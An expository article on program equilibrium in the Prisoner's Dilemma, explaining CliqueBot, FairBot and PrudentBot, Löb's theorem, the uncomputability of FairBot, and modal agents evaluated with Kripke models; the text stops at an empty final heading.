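# Idealised agents in game theory and what they can say about real systems

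## Background: players that are programs

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models usually describe idealised agents, who know the whole situation, reason without error and never run out of time. Theorists know that these assumptions are false of real people and machines, but make them to keep the models simple enough for exact results. Since the 1980s, some theorists have replaced the perfectly rational player with a computer program whose code the opponent can read. This makes it possible to define precisely what the players know about each other, but it also brings the limits of computation into the game, and several of the players defined in this literature could not run on any computer. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about real systems from such players.

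### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are from Howard (1988), *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

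If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns Row one more in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for Column. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Repeating the game a fixed number of times does not lead to cooperation, because both players will defect in the last round, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

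In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway. If both players are completely rational and in the same position, they will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. They can then only get 2 each or 1 each, so a rational player should choose the action that leads to 2. Howard called the argument unusual, and he did not want to settle whether one person's choice can "necessitate" another's. He built a model in which something like Rapoport's reasoning could be checked. Its players are programs, and each has the other's algorithm as data, which replaces the assumption that they know each other to be rational.

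### Program games and program equilibrium

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the model its standard form. It starts from an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and outputs an action or a probability for each action. These outputs determine the payoffs as in the original game. A strategy in this program game is a choice of program. Let U₁(p₁, p₂) be player 1's payoff when the players submit p₁ and p₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if no other program q gives U₁(q, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂), and the same is true for player 2.

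The definition relies on the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare, which Tennenholtz takes from John von Neumann's early work on computers. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers on a shared machine must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would like to keep their own space closed and have the other open theirs.

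If a program never produces an output, the payoffs are undefined. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a programming language without loops, in which every program stops. Howard requires each program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Much of the difficulty with more capable players comes from dropping such restrictions.

The simplest program that achieves cooperation is CliqueBot, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It plays C if the opponent's text is identical to its own, and D otherwise. When both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects, so Row gets at most 1, and 0 if the new program cooperates. The same is true for Column, so neither player can gain by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

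The dominance argument is still correct, but it compares Row's two actions while Column's action stays fixed, and in the program game only Column's program stays fixed. When Row switches from CliqueBot to a program that always defects, Column's program reads a different text and its output changes from C to D. Howard illustrated CliqueBot's advantage with an imaginary tournament in which five copies of CliqueBot (he called it MIRROR) and five copies of a program that always defects each play every other entrant once. Each defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot scores 2 points against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

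CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Even with CliqueBot available, two programs that defect whatever they read are still in equilibrium, since nothing Row could submit would earn more than 1 against such a program.

Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. If a pair of strategies, pure or mixed, gives each player at least the payoff that player could guarantee against any opponent, then some program equilibrium produces it. The construction extends CliqueBot. Both players submit the same text, which assigns a strategy to each of them, and if the texts differ, the program plays whatever most limits the opponent's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1, so there is an equilibrium in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates only half the time, giving Row an average of 1 and Column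 2.5. Program equilibrium therefore allows cooperation but does not determine which of many possible outcomes the players will reach.

### Why one changed comment destroys cooperation

Programmers write comments in their code, which are remarks for human readers that the computer ignores. Suppose Row's programmer adds a comment to CliqueBot and Column's does not. The two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts now differ, so both comparisons fail, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. Howard illustrated the problem with a few extra spaces in one line. He wrote that the result would be a population of many types that cooperate within a type and not across types, "although the differences between types are minute".

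Preston McAfee, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, had found the same solution as Howard in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard wrote his version in BASIC, and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, the mathematical theory of what programs can compute. As LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, the two programs would have defected against each other. CliqueBots cooperate only if their programmers have agreed on the exact text beforehand, and reading each other's source code cannot replace that agreement. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria of Tennenholtz's theorem "very brittle" in general.

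Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else. He also noted that one could write two different programs, P and Q, that recognise each other and cooperate. One could also give the program a list of approved texts, but its author would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with. These partial repairs all still compare texts, whereas the payoff depends on what the opponent does.

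A program can try to find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's program. If the opponent uses the same method, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on, and neither ever reaches an answer. A program that responds to its opponent's behaviour therefore needs another way to establish facts about the opponent's source code. How it can do this is a question for the theory of computation.

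### How a program can refer to its own text

CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. It cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on without end. Tennenholtz's language avoids this problem by having built-in names for the programs of both players. Howard showed that a program can obtain its own text without these names.

His solution is a text in two parts: instructions, then the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the text being examined begins with the quoted words and that the rest is those words in quotation marks. A text passes only if it is identical to the one doing the checking. The program avoids endless nesting by using its single stored copy twice, once as the pattern for each part. Howard's BASIC program likewise stores its working lines as data and goes through them twice,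 first as they stand and then with the word DATA in front of each.

Programmers call this technique quining. A general theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that it always works. If a program could do something when given its own text, some program can do the same thing without being given the text. The diagonal lemma is a parallel result for formulas of arithmetic. A definition such as "cooperate if the opponent cooperates with this very program" is therefore legitimate, even though it looks circular.

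### From Binmore to Tennenholtz

McAfee's article remained unpublished, and most readers met the idea through other work. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, represented players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he supposed that the machines begin by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which are whole numbers that encode a text. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Howard credited him with the image of players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, but drew the opposite conclusion about cooperation. He learned of McAfee's result only when his own paper was about to be printed. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, accordingly credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it sixteen years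 later.

### What a program can compute

A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input, however much time or memory it needs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes the idea as calculability in principle, by a mechanical procedure that someone carries out "tirelessly and without error". Perfect play in chess is computable in this sense because a program could work through every possible game, but it is not feasible because no real machine has enough time or memory to do so.

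Some functions are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is deciding, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose that a program H always did this correctly. One could then write a program G that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. G enters an endless loop if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption, so no program solves the halting problem.

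The result rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it stops. For many individual programs the answer is easy to find. Tennenholtz's programs, for example, all stop because they have no loops. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of running can confirm that a program will go on forever.

### What it means to prove a fact about a program

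A proof can sometimes answer a question about a program that running the program cannot. Such proofs usually use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA concerns only numbers, addition and multiplication, but numbers can encode texts and the finite list of steps in a program's finished run. "CliqueBot cooperates with CliqueBot" thus becomes the arithmetical statement that a number with certain checkable properties exists. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, and a simple program can check it.

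If a program stops with output C, PA proves that it does, since one can write the run out step by step as a proof. But some programs run forever although PA cannot prove it. If PA proved every true statement of the form "p never stops", and no false ones, a program could determine whether any given p stops by running p and searching for a proof that it never stops at the same time, since one of the two would always succeed. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

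Since proofs are finite texts, PA can also express statements about its own proofs. The sentence □p is the arithmetical statement that p has a proof in PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the difference between "PA proves p", a claim a mathematician makes about the system from outside, and □p, a sentence that can appear as a line in a PA proof.

The difference matters even for DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects but, as Barasz and colleagues note, it does not prove that DefectBot's cooperation is unprovable in PA. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates", so ruling out a proof of that sentence means asserting that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The stronger system PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA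 is consistent, does prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation.

### Löb's theorem

One might expect PA at least to prove, for any sentence p, that if p is provable then p is true. Löb's theorem shows how rarely it does:

**If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.**

In other words, PA proves "if PA proves p, then p" only when it already proves p. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps. Suppose that PA proves □p → p, and add the denial of p to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that PA has no proof of p. But if PA has no proof of p, adding the denial of p causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, which also applies to this system, it must be inconsistent. PA therefore contradicts the denial of p, which means that PA proves p.

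The logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that illustrates Löb's theorem. Let h be the sentence "h has a proof in PA". It resembles the liar's "this sentence is false" but doesn't lead to a paradox. h is true if it has a proof and false if it doesn't, and its wording doesn't appear to settle which. But PA immediately proves □h → h, because h is the claim that □h. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves h, so h is true.

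Barasz and colleagues applied the theorem to players. Their FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so extra spaces and comments in the opponent's code make no difference. This definition raises three questions. The first is whether FairBot is computable, meaning that some program gives its answer against every opponent. The second is whether, if some version of FairBot does halt, anyone can run it with a practical amount of computation; LaVictoire and colleagues mention "intractably long computations". The third is whether the model resembles any real system closely enough for its theorems to apply, since they also describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as notably artificial.

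## FairBot and the halting problem

### A formula of arithmetic

FairBot follows one rule against every opponent X:

**FairBot plays C if PA proves "X plays C against FairBot", and otherwise it plays D.**

Barasz and colleagues print this rule as a few lines of code with an "if" and an "else", but the players in their paper are formulas of arithmetic with one blank for a number, not programs. X cooperates with Y if X's formula is true when its blank is filled with Y's Gödel number, and defects if it is false. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is a formula that is true for every number, and DefectBot is its negation. FairBot is the formula stating that "X cooperates with FairBot" has a proof in PA, and the diagonal lemma allows it to refer to itself.

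Each of these statements is true or false even if nobody can find out which. FairBot therefore has a definite action against every opponent, but there may be no procedure that can find that action.

FairBot began as a program that looked only for proofs below some large fixed length. Barasz and colleagues traced it to a 2010 online post when they announced their paper. In the paper, they drop the limit because proofs about programs that call each other are untidy and depend on "delicate bounds". They admit that this is a "bait-and-switch" but defend it because all the tools they use have bounded versions. In their version of the paper, LaVictoire and colleagues let the players consult an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable, and they describe the unlimited computing power as mainly a "conceptual simplification".

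### Why FairBot cooperates with itself

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem to fit its rule. Most people expect defection, since each player needs a proof about the other before it cooperates and neither seems able to go first. Critch (2016) reported in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face a version of this question with a very large limit on proof length, and that all of them gave the wrong answer at first.

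Let p be the sentence "FairBot plays C against FairBot". By FairBot's rule, if PA proves p, then FairBot plays C against its copy, which is what p states. This follows from the definition alone, so PA proves it:

PA proves □p → p.

PA therefore proves p by Löb's theorem. This meets FairBot's condition for cooperating, so both copies play C and get 2 each. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. p is a Henkin sentence, since it is true exactly when it has a proof.

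The same reasoning does not work for defection, because FairBot does not look for proofs of defection. To prove that FairBot defects against its copy, PA would have to prove that p has no proof. As with DefectBot, PA would then be proving its own consistency, which it cannot do.

This proof relies on the two players being the same formula, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". Their second proof covers two FairBots with different texts, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be "FB₁ plays C against FB₂" and B be "FB₂ plays C against FB₁", and write ∧ for "and".

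1. PA proves □A → B, because FB₂ cooperates if A has a proof. It proves □B → A for the same reason.
2. PA therefore proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of A ∧ B can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B. PA proves this too: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both players cooperate.

The proof does not rely on comparing the two texts, and the two players can even use different axioms. One could look for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA with the added, false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both systems prove everything PA proves, so each player still has the proof it needs.

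### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable. Levine states the assumption more narrowly, requiring only that PA be right about the outputs of these programs.

Soundness matters because the version of FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. Suppose its opponent searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates if it finds one. The false axiom implies that the search will succeed, so this FairBot can prove that its opponent cooperates, and it plays C. But PA contains no contradiction, so the opponent never cooperates, which counts as defecting. The standard FairBot avoids this as long as PA is sound, which few mathematicians doubt. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot.

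Two FairBots are in equilibrium because neither player can gain by replacing its FairBot with something else. When FairBot cooperates, its opponent is also cooperating and gets 2. When FairBot defects, its opponent gets at most 1. According to Barasz and colleagues, FairBot's main weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting.

### Why no program computes FairBot

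No program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, concludes that FairBot without a length limit is "not actually a computer program in the usual sense". A reduction from the halting problem shows that the sentences FairBot needs, which are all about an opponent's cooperation, are no easier to decide than sentences in general.

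Let M be any program together with a fixed input. From M we can build an opponent X_M that ignores the text it receives, runs M, and plays C if M stops.

- If M stops, then X_M plays C after a finite number of steps, and PA proves that it does. FairBot therefore plays C.
- If M never stops, then X_M never plays C. The sentence "X_M plays C against FairBot" is false, so PA, being sound, does not prove it. FairBot therefore plays D.

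FairBot thus cooperates with X_M exactly when M stops. Suppose that some program F gave FairBot's action against every opponent. We could then find out whether M stops by adding the few lines that turn M into X_M and running F on the result. F would output C if M stops and D if it runs forever. F would therefore solve the halting problem, so F does not exist.

For example, suppose M checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, states that there is no such number. FairBot defects against this X_M if the conjecture is true and cooperates if it is false, so computing FairBot's action would settle the conjecture.

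No program could play as FairBot does against every opponent, however much speed and memory it had. Perfect chess is different, since a program with enough of both could play it.

### What a halting oracle would add

FairBot is no harder than the halting problem either. Suppose a player has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program stops. For each opponent X, the player writes a program that searches all finite texts in order of length for a PA proof of "X plays C against FairBot" and stops when it finds one. This program stops exactly when such a proof exists, so the player asks the oracle a single question, whether the program stops, and plays C if the answer is yes and D if it is no.

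The oracle only has to decide whether the proof search halts, and that search is an ordinary program even if the opponent also uses an oracle. The search checks proofs of a sentence about the opponent, which is a mechanical task, and never runs the opponent. Two FairBots with oracles can therefore play each other.

The wiki entry *Modal combat* gives its players a halting oracle. It concedes that this assumption is "a bit overpowered" but calls such players a useful, though unrealistic, proxy for superintelligence. The comparison is weak on this point because a superintelligent computer would still be running a program, and the halting theorem applies to all programs, however capable. The entry's other remark, that some of the results have bounded versions, is a better defence.

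### The trouble with "otherwise"

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Only the second part of this rule is uncomputable. A program that checks every possible proof will eventually find a proof of the opponent's cooperation if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, so defecting requires determining that an endless search will fail.

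If we leave out this instruction, we get a real program, which we can call one-sided FairBot. It searches the proofs of PA one by one for a proof that its opponent plays C when given one-sided FairBot's text. If it finds one, it plays C and stops. Otherwise it runs forever. Such a program exists by Kleene's theorem, even though it must refer to its own text.

One-sided FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Let q be the sentence "one-sided FairBot plays C when given its own text". If q has a proof, the search will reach it after finitely many steps, and the program will play C. PA proves this implication, □q → q, so by Löb's theorem it also proves q. Each copy therefore finds a proof of q, plays C and stops. This may take an enormous amount of time, but it requires no oracle or infinite computation.

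One-sided FairBot never halts against DefectBot. It searches for a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, and no such proof exists, so FairBot never cooperates or defects.

An obvious improvement is to search for proofs of the opponent's defection at the same time, and to play D if one is found first. This program stops against every opponent that stops, including DefectBot, because PA proves what such an opponent plays. But it cannot respond correctly to every X_M, or it would solve the halting problem. The second search also undermines the argument for self-cooperation. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove that if a proof of cooperation exists, the player cooperates. The new program cooperates only if no proof of defection comes earlier in the search, so this implication no longer follows from the program's definition.

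### Counting an endless run as defection

One could instead change the rules of the game. Oesterheld assumes that programs either always halt or, if they don't, count as playing some default action, "say, D". With D as the default, one-sided FairBot implements FairBot's full rule. It plays C if a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists and otherwise runs forever, which counts as defection. Every pair of programs now has definite payoffs, and the proofs of self-cooperation and unexploitability apply to a real program.

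However, a referee still has to work out the payoffs. Suppose the referee watches one-sided FairBot play an unfamiliar opponent and sees no output after a year. The search may succeed the next day, which would make the action C, or it may never succeed, which would make it D. To announce D, the referee must know that the program will never stop, and no general method can establish this. The new rule makes the game well defined, but its results are still not computable, because the rule only moves the uncomputable step from the player to the referee.

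A referee with a deadline could always announce a result, and Howard's fixed time limit works this way. But a deadline also turns some cooperation into defection, because a player that would have found its proof a minute later counts as defecting. Two copies of FairBot then cooperate only if they find their proof in time, and the argument from Löb's theorem does not show that they will.

The choice of default also affects who wins. If an endless run counted as cooperation, one-sided FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0. Counting an endless run as defection is a convention that the mathematics doesn't require, but one-sided FairBot's safety depends on it.

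### Assuming that opponents halt

Theorists can also restrict the opponents to programs that stop on every text they receive, since the reduction used an opponent that may run forever. The player then needs no proofs, because it can run the opponent on the player's own text and copy the result. This program, called the simulator, cooperates with every such opponent that cooperates with it and defects against every one that defects.

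The simulator works only against opponents that halt, but two simulators playing each other run forever. The table compares the simulator with the two versions of FairBot.

| Opponent | FairBot (a formula) | One-sided FairBot (a program) | Simulator (a program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | runs forever | D |
| Its own copy | C | C | runs forever |
| X_M, where M never stops | D | runs forever | runs forever |

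The two programs fail against different opponents, and they cooperate when they play each other. One-sided FairBot looks for a proof that the simulator will play C. If such a proof exists, one-sided FairBot finds it and plays C, so the simulator, which copies that action, plays C too. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Oesterheld uses the same argument for an unlimited FairBot and a simulator that sometimes cooperates at random instead of running its opponent.

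Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make a weaker assumption. They admit only sets of programs that are "mutually halting", meaning that each program stops when it plays any program in the set, including a copy of itself. They focus on programs that search for proofs up to a length limit, to avoid endless mutual simulation.

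This condition guarantees that every match has a result, but a fair program may still not exist. OppositeBot, for example, runs its opponent and plays the opposite action, except that it plays D against its own copy. Let F be any other program that stops against OppositeBot, so that OppositeBot also stops against F. If F plays C, OppositeBot plays D and exploits it. If F plays D, OppositeBot plays C, so F has defected against a cooperator. Therefore, no program in a mutually halting set with OppositeBot can cooperate with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it.

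The formula FairBot defects against OppositeBot. Let r be the sentence "FairBot plays D against OppositeBot". OppositeBot cooperates exactly when r is true, so FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves r. If PA proved r, FairBot would cooperate and r would be false, which is impossible if PA is sound. So PA cannot prove r, which means FairBot defects and r is true. Gödel's unprovable sentence works the same way. FairBot defects even though OppositeBot cooperates, because PA cannot prove that OppositeBot cooperates.

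*Uncomputability in CPSC421/501*, a set of university course notes, traces results such as the undecidability of the halting problem to self-reference combined with negation. FairBot's match against its copy involves self-reference without negation, and Löb's theorem shows that the two cooperate. OppositeBot adds negation to the self-reference.

### Whether FairBot is an agent

The mathematician Andrew Critch's main complaint about the 2014 paper was that it gave no program for its agents. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, he wrote that they are "not actually algorithms" but non-computable functions, which the paper defines by the conditions they must satisfy without constructing them. He later called them "non-computable logical entities". He also pointed out that the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had used similar players, also written as formulas, in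 2012.

In an online discussion of FairBot, one reader doubted that a circular definition could define anything. Another replied that programs can refer to their own text, but objected that a FairBot that might never halt is no more a proper agent than an empty endless loop. This objection does not apply to the formula, which has an action against every opponent but no procedure for choosing one. It does apply to one-sided FairBot, whose procedure sometimes never produces an action. Unlike an empty loop, though, one-sided FairBot acts against CooperateBot, its own copy and the simulator. Whether that makes it an agent depends on whether a player must be able to defect as well as cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it must, since the rules require each player to choose C or D.

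Critch was more concerned with whether the surprising cooperation comes from infinite resources. He compared it to the way an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself, which no finite set can be. Perhaps only an unlimited reasoner could have such a complete model of itself. One-sided FairBot partly answers this worry. Its search for a proof that it cooperates with itself ends after finitely many steps, so cooperation does not require an infinite computation, although reliable defection does.

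But the proof that one-sided FairBot cooperates depends on its searching without limit. PA proves □q → q because the program will find any proof of q, however long. Critch considered a bounded FairBot that searches proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. For this program, PA proves only that a proof of cooperation within that limit would lead to cooperation. If the shortest proof were longer, the program would miss it and defect. Löb's theorem requires the implication to hold for proofs of any length, so it does not apply to the bounded program.

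## Calculating what uncomputable players would do

No program can play as FairBot does against every opponent, but a few lines of proof were enough to determine what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues showed that a short calculation can likewise determine the outcome of a match between any two players in a class they call modal agents. The calculation doesn't require running either player or searching for proofs in PA.

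### Modal agents

A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions are provable. Write [X(Y)] for "X plays C against Y" and ↔ for "if and only if". FairBot's rule against an opponent X is then

[FairBot(X)] ↔ □[X(FairBot)].

In general, X is a modal agent if there is a formula φ and a list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

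[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

The formula can combine its parts with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but every statement about Z must be inside a □. An agent that considers only its own match, like FairBot, has rank 0. CooperateBot, whose formula is always true, and DefectBot, whose formula is always false, are also modal agents of rank 0. An agent that also considers how Z plays against rank-0 agents has rank 1, and so on. The ranks prevent an endless chain of players defined in terms of one another.

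The requirement about □ gives each match a definite result. Consider a player that cooperates if and only if its opponent cooperates, with no mention of proof. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit this rule when the player meets its copy, and no pair of actions fits when it meets a player that does the opposite of its opponent. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had studied program games by looking for combinations of actions that fit the players' rules, and Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such combinations or none.

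### The logic GL and its fixed points

Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, is a logic for reasoning about what PA can prove. Its formulas contain only letters standing for sentences, the usual connectives, □ for "PA proves", and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent". GL adds two principles and a rule to ordinary logic. The first principle is that if p → q and p are both provable, so is q. The second is Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. The rule is that if GL proves p, it also proves □p. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic.

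GL has a fixed-point theorem. If every p in the formula φ(p) is inside a □, then there is a formula ψ, without p, for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. The equation p ↔ □p, which describes FairBot against its copy, has the solution "true". The equation p ↔ ¬□p, where ¬ means "not", has the solution ¬□⊥. The sentence r from FairBot's match against OppositeBot satisfies this second equation, so r is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the claim that PA is consistent.

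When two modal agents meet, one formula gives X's action in terms of Y's, and the other gives Y's in terms of X's. Substituting one formula into the other leaves an equation with a single unknown, and the theorem guarantees exactly one solution. The formulas therefore determine the outcome, regardless of comments in the code, programming languages or Gödel numberings.

### Evaluating a match world by world

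Filling in a table gives the solution. Its columns are "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the connectives have their usual meaning within each world. The only new rule is that **□p is true at a world if p is true at every lower-numbered world**. Logicians call this arrangement a Kripke model. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, an online post about these players, compares it to the truth tables of elementary logic, which also settle questions without a written proof.

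World 0 has no worlds below it, so every □p is true there, including □⊥. At world 1, □p is true exactly when p is true at world 0. At world 2, □p is true exactly when p is true at both 0 and 1. Since a modal agent's action depends only on statements inside a □, its action at each world depends only on what happened at lower worlds. One can therefore fill in the table from left to right without circularity.

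When FairBot plays against its copy, both play C at world 0, because everything counts as provable there. At world 1 each plays C because the other did so at world 0, and the same reasoning applies at every later world. Against DefectBot, FairBot also plays C at world 0, where even "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable. But DefectBot plays D at world 0, so FairBot's condition is false from world 1 on, and FairBot plays D.

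The answer is the action that eventually stays constant from one world to the next. World 0 is like a situation in which PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at each later world one more system in this series is consistent. If PA is sound, all of them are consistent, so no single world matches the truth. But a formula contains only finitely many boxes, so its value stops changing at some world, and that final value is the true one. The table also indicates which assumptions are needed to prove the result. An action that is constant from world 0 is provable in PA, and one that is constant only from world 1 requires PA+1.

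The calculation can stop once no statement of the form □p changes between one world and the next, because none will change after that. As the worlds go up, each such statement can change only once, from true to false. A match with N of these statements, counting those in any other matches the players consider, therefore settles by world N at the latest.

The same method can show that two players with different rules behave identically. The post on Kripke frames describes a FairBot, based on an idea of James Payor's, that cooperates if PA proves that a proof of its own cooperation would imply the opponent's cooperation. It takes the same action as the original FairBot at every world and against every modal opponent. A later post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, notes this equivalence and asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter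 found a counterexample, which matters for the next player.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is wrong to cooperate with CooperateBot, and defend this view with an example they admit is facetious. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Barasz and colleagues add that a virus able to predict its host's behaviour, and to mutate accordingly, would be a different case.

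Their improved player, PrudentBot, adds a test of whether the opponent can be provoked into defecting:

**PrudentBot plays C if PA proves "X plays C against PrudentBot" and PA+1 proves "X plays D against DefectBot". Otherwise it plays D.**

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. To write the rule in GL, we can use the fact that PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from PA's consistency:

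[PrudentBot(X)] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DefectBot)]).

World 0 is the only world in the table where □⊥ is true, so the condition ¬□⊥ excludes only that world from PrudentBot's test against DefectBot.

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot plays C at world 0, where every □ statement is true. It plays C again at world 1, because its test of whether the opponent defects against DefectBot ignores world 0, the only lower world. At world 2 the test also covers world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the test fails and PrudentBot plays D from then on. Because PrudentBot plays C twice before switching, one must check that the truth values of the □ statements have settled, and not only the actions, before stopping the calculation.

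To work out PrudentBot's match against FairBot, we need FairBot's row against DefectBot, which is D from world 1 on. PrudentBot's test doesn't cover world 0, so FairBot passes it at every world. PrudentBot then only has to search for a proof that FairBot cooperates, so the match runs exactly like one between two FairBots.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
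| FairBot, its copy | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot with both searches in PA, FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D |

The last row shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If its test used PA alone, the test would include world 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot would defect from world 1 on and FairBot from world 2 on. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and, as Duclaux and colleagues explain, PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that this search fails. For the same reason, a PrudentBot with both searches in PA would defect against a copy of itself.

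In the comments on the Kripke post, its author proposed a PrudentBot that considers only its own match. It checks what the opponent would do given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and given a proof that it defects. The author then worked through FairBot against DefectBot, was surprised that this required a consistency assumption, and concluded that the problem "seems fatal" to the proposal.

Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank-0 agent can cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does. Suppose such an agent and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent does, and PA can then prove that FairBot cooperates too. But PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates, and a rank-0 formula uses no other information about the opponent, so the agent has to treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike. To treat them differently, a modal agent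 must consider how its opponent plays against some third player. One commenter on the Kripke post found PrudentBot's choice of DefectBot as the third player "a little hacked", and the theorem doesn't show that it has to be DefectBot.

PA+1 is not always strong enough either. The comments on *Is there only one FairBot?* give a counterexample, a player that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This player is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, so it seems a good partner. But against DefectBot it plays C at worlds 0 and 1 and switches to D only at world 2. PrudentBot's test includes world 1, so PrudentBot defects against this player. Using PA+2 for the test would solve this case. Barasz and colleagues remark that using a much stronger system for the test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more players without making it less safe, since it still requires a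 PA proof that its opponent cooperates.

### Checking the results by computer

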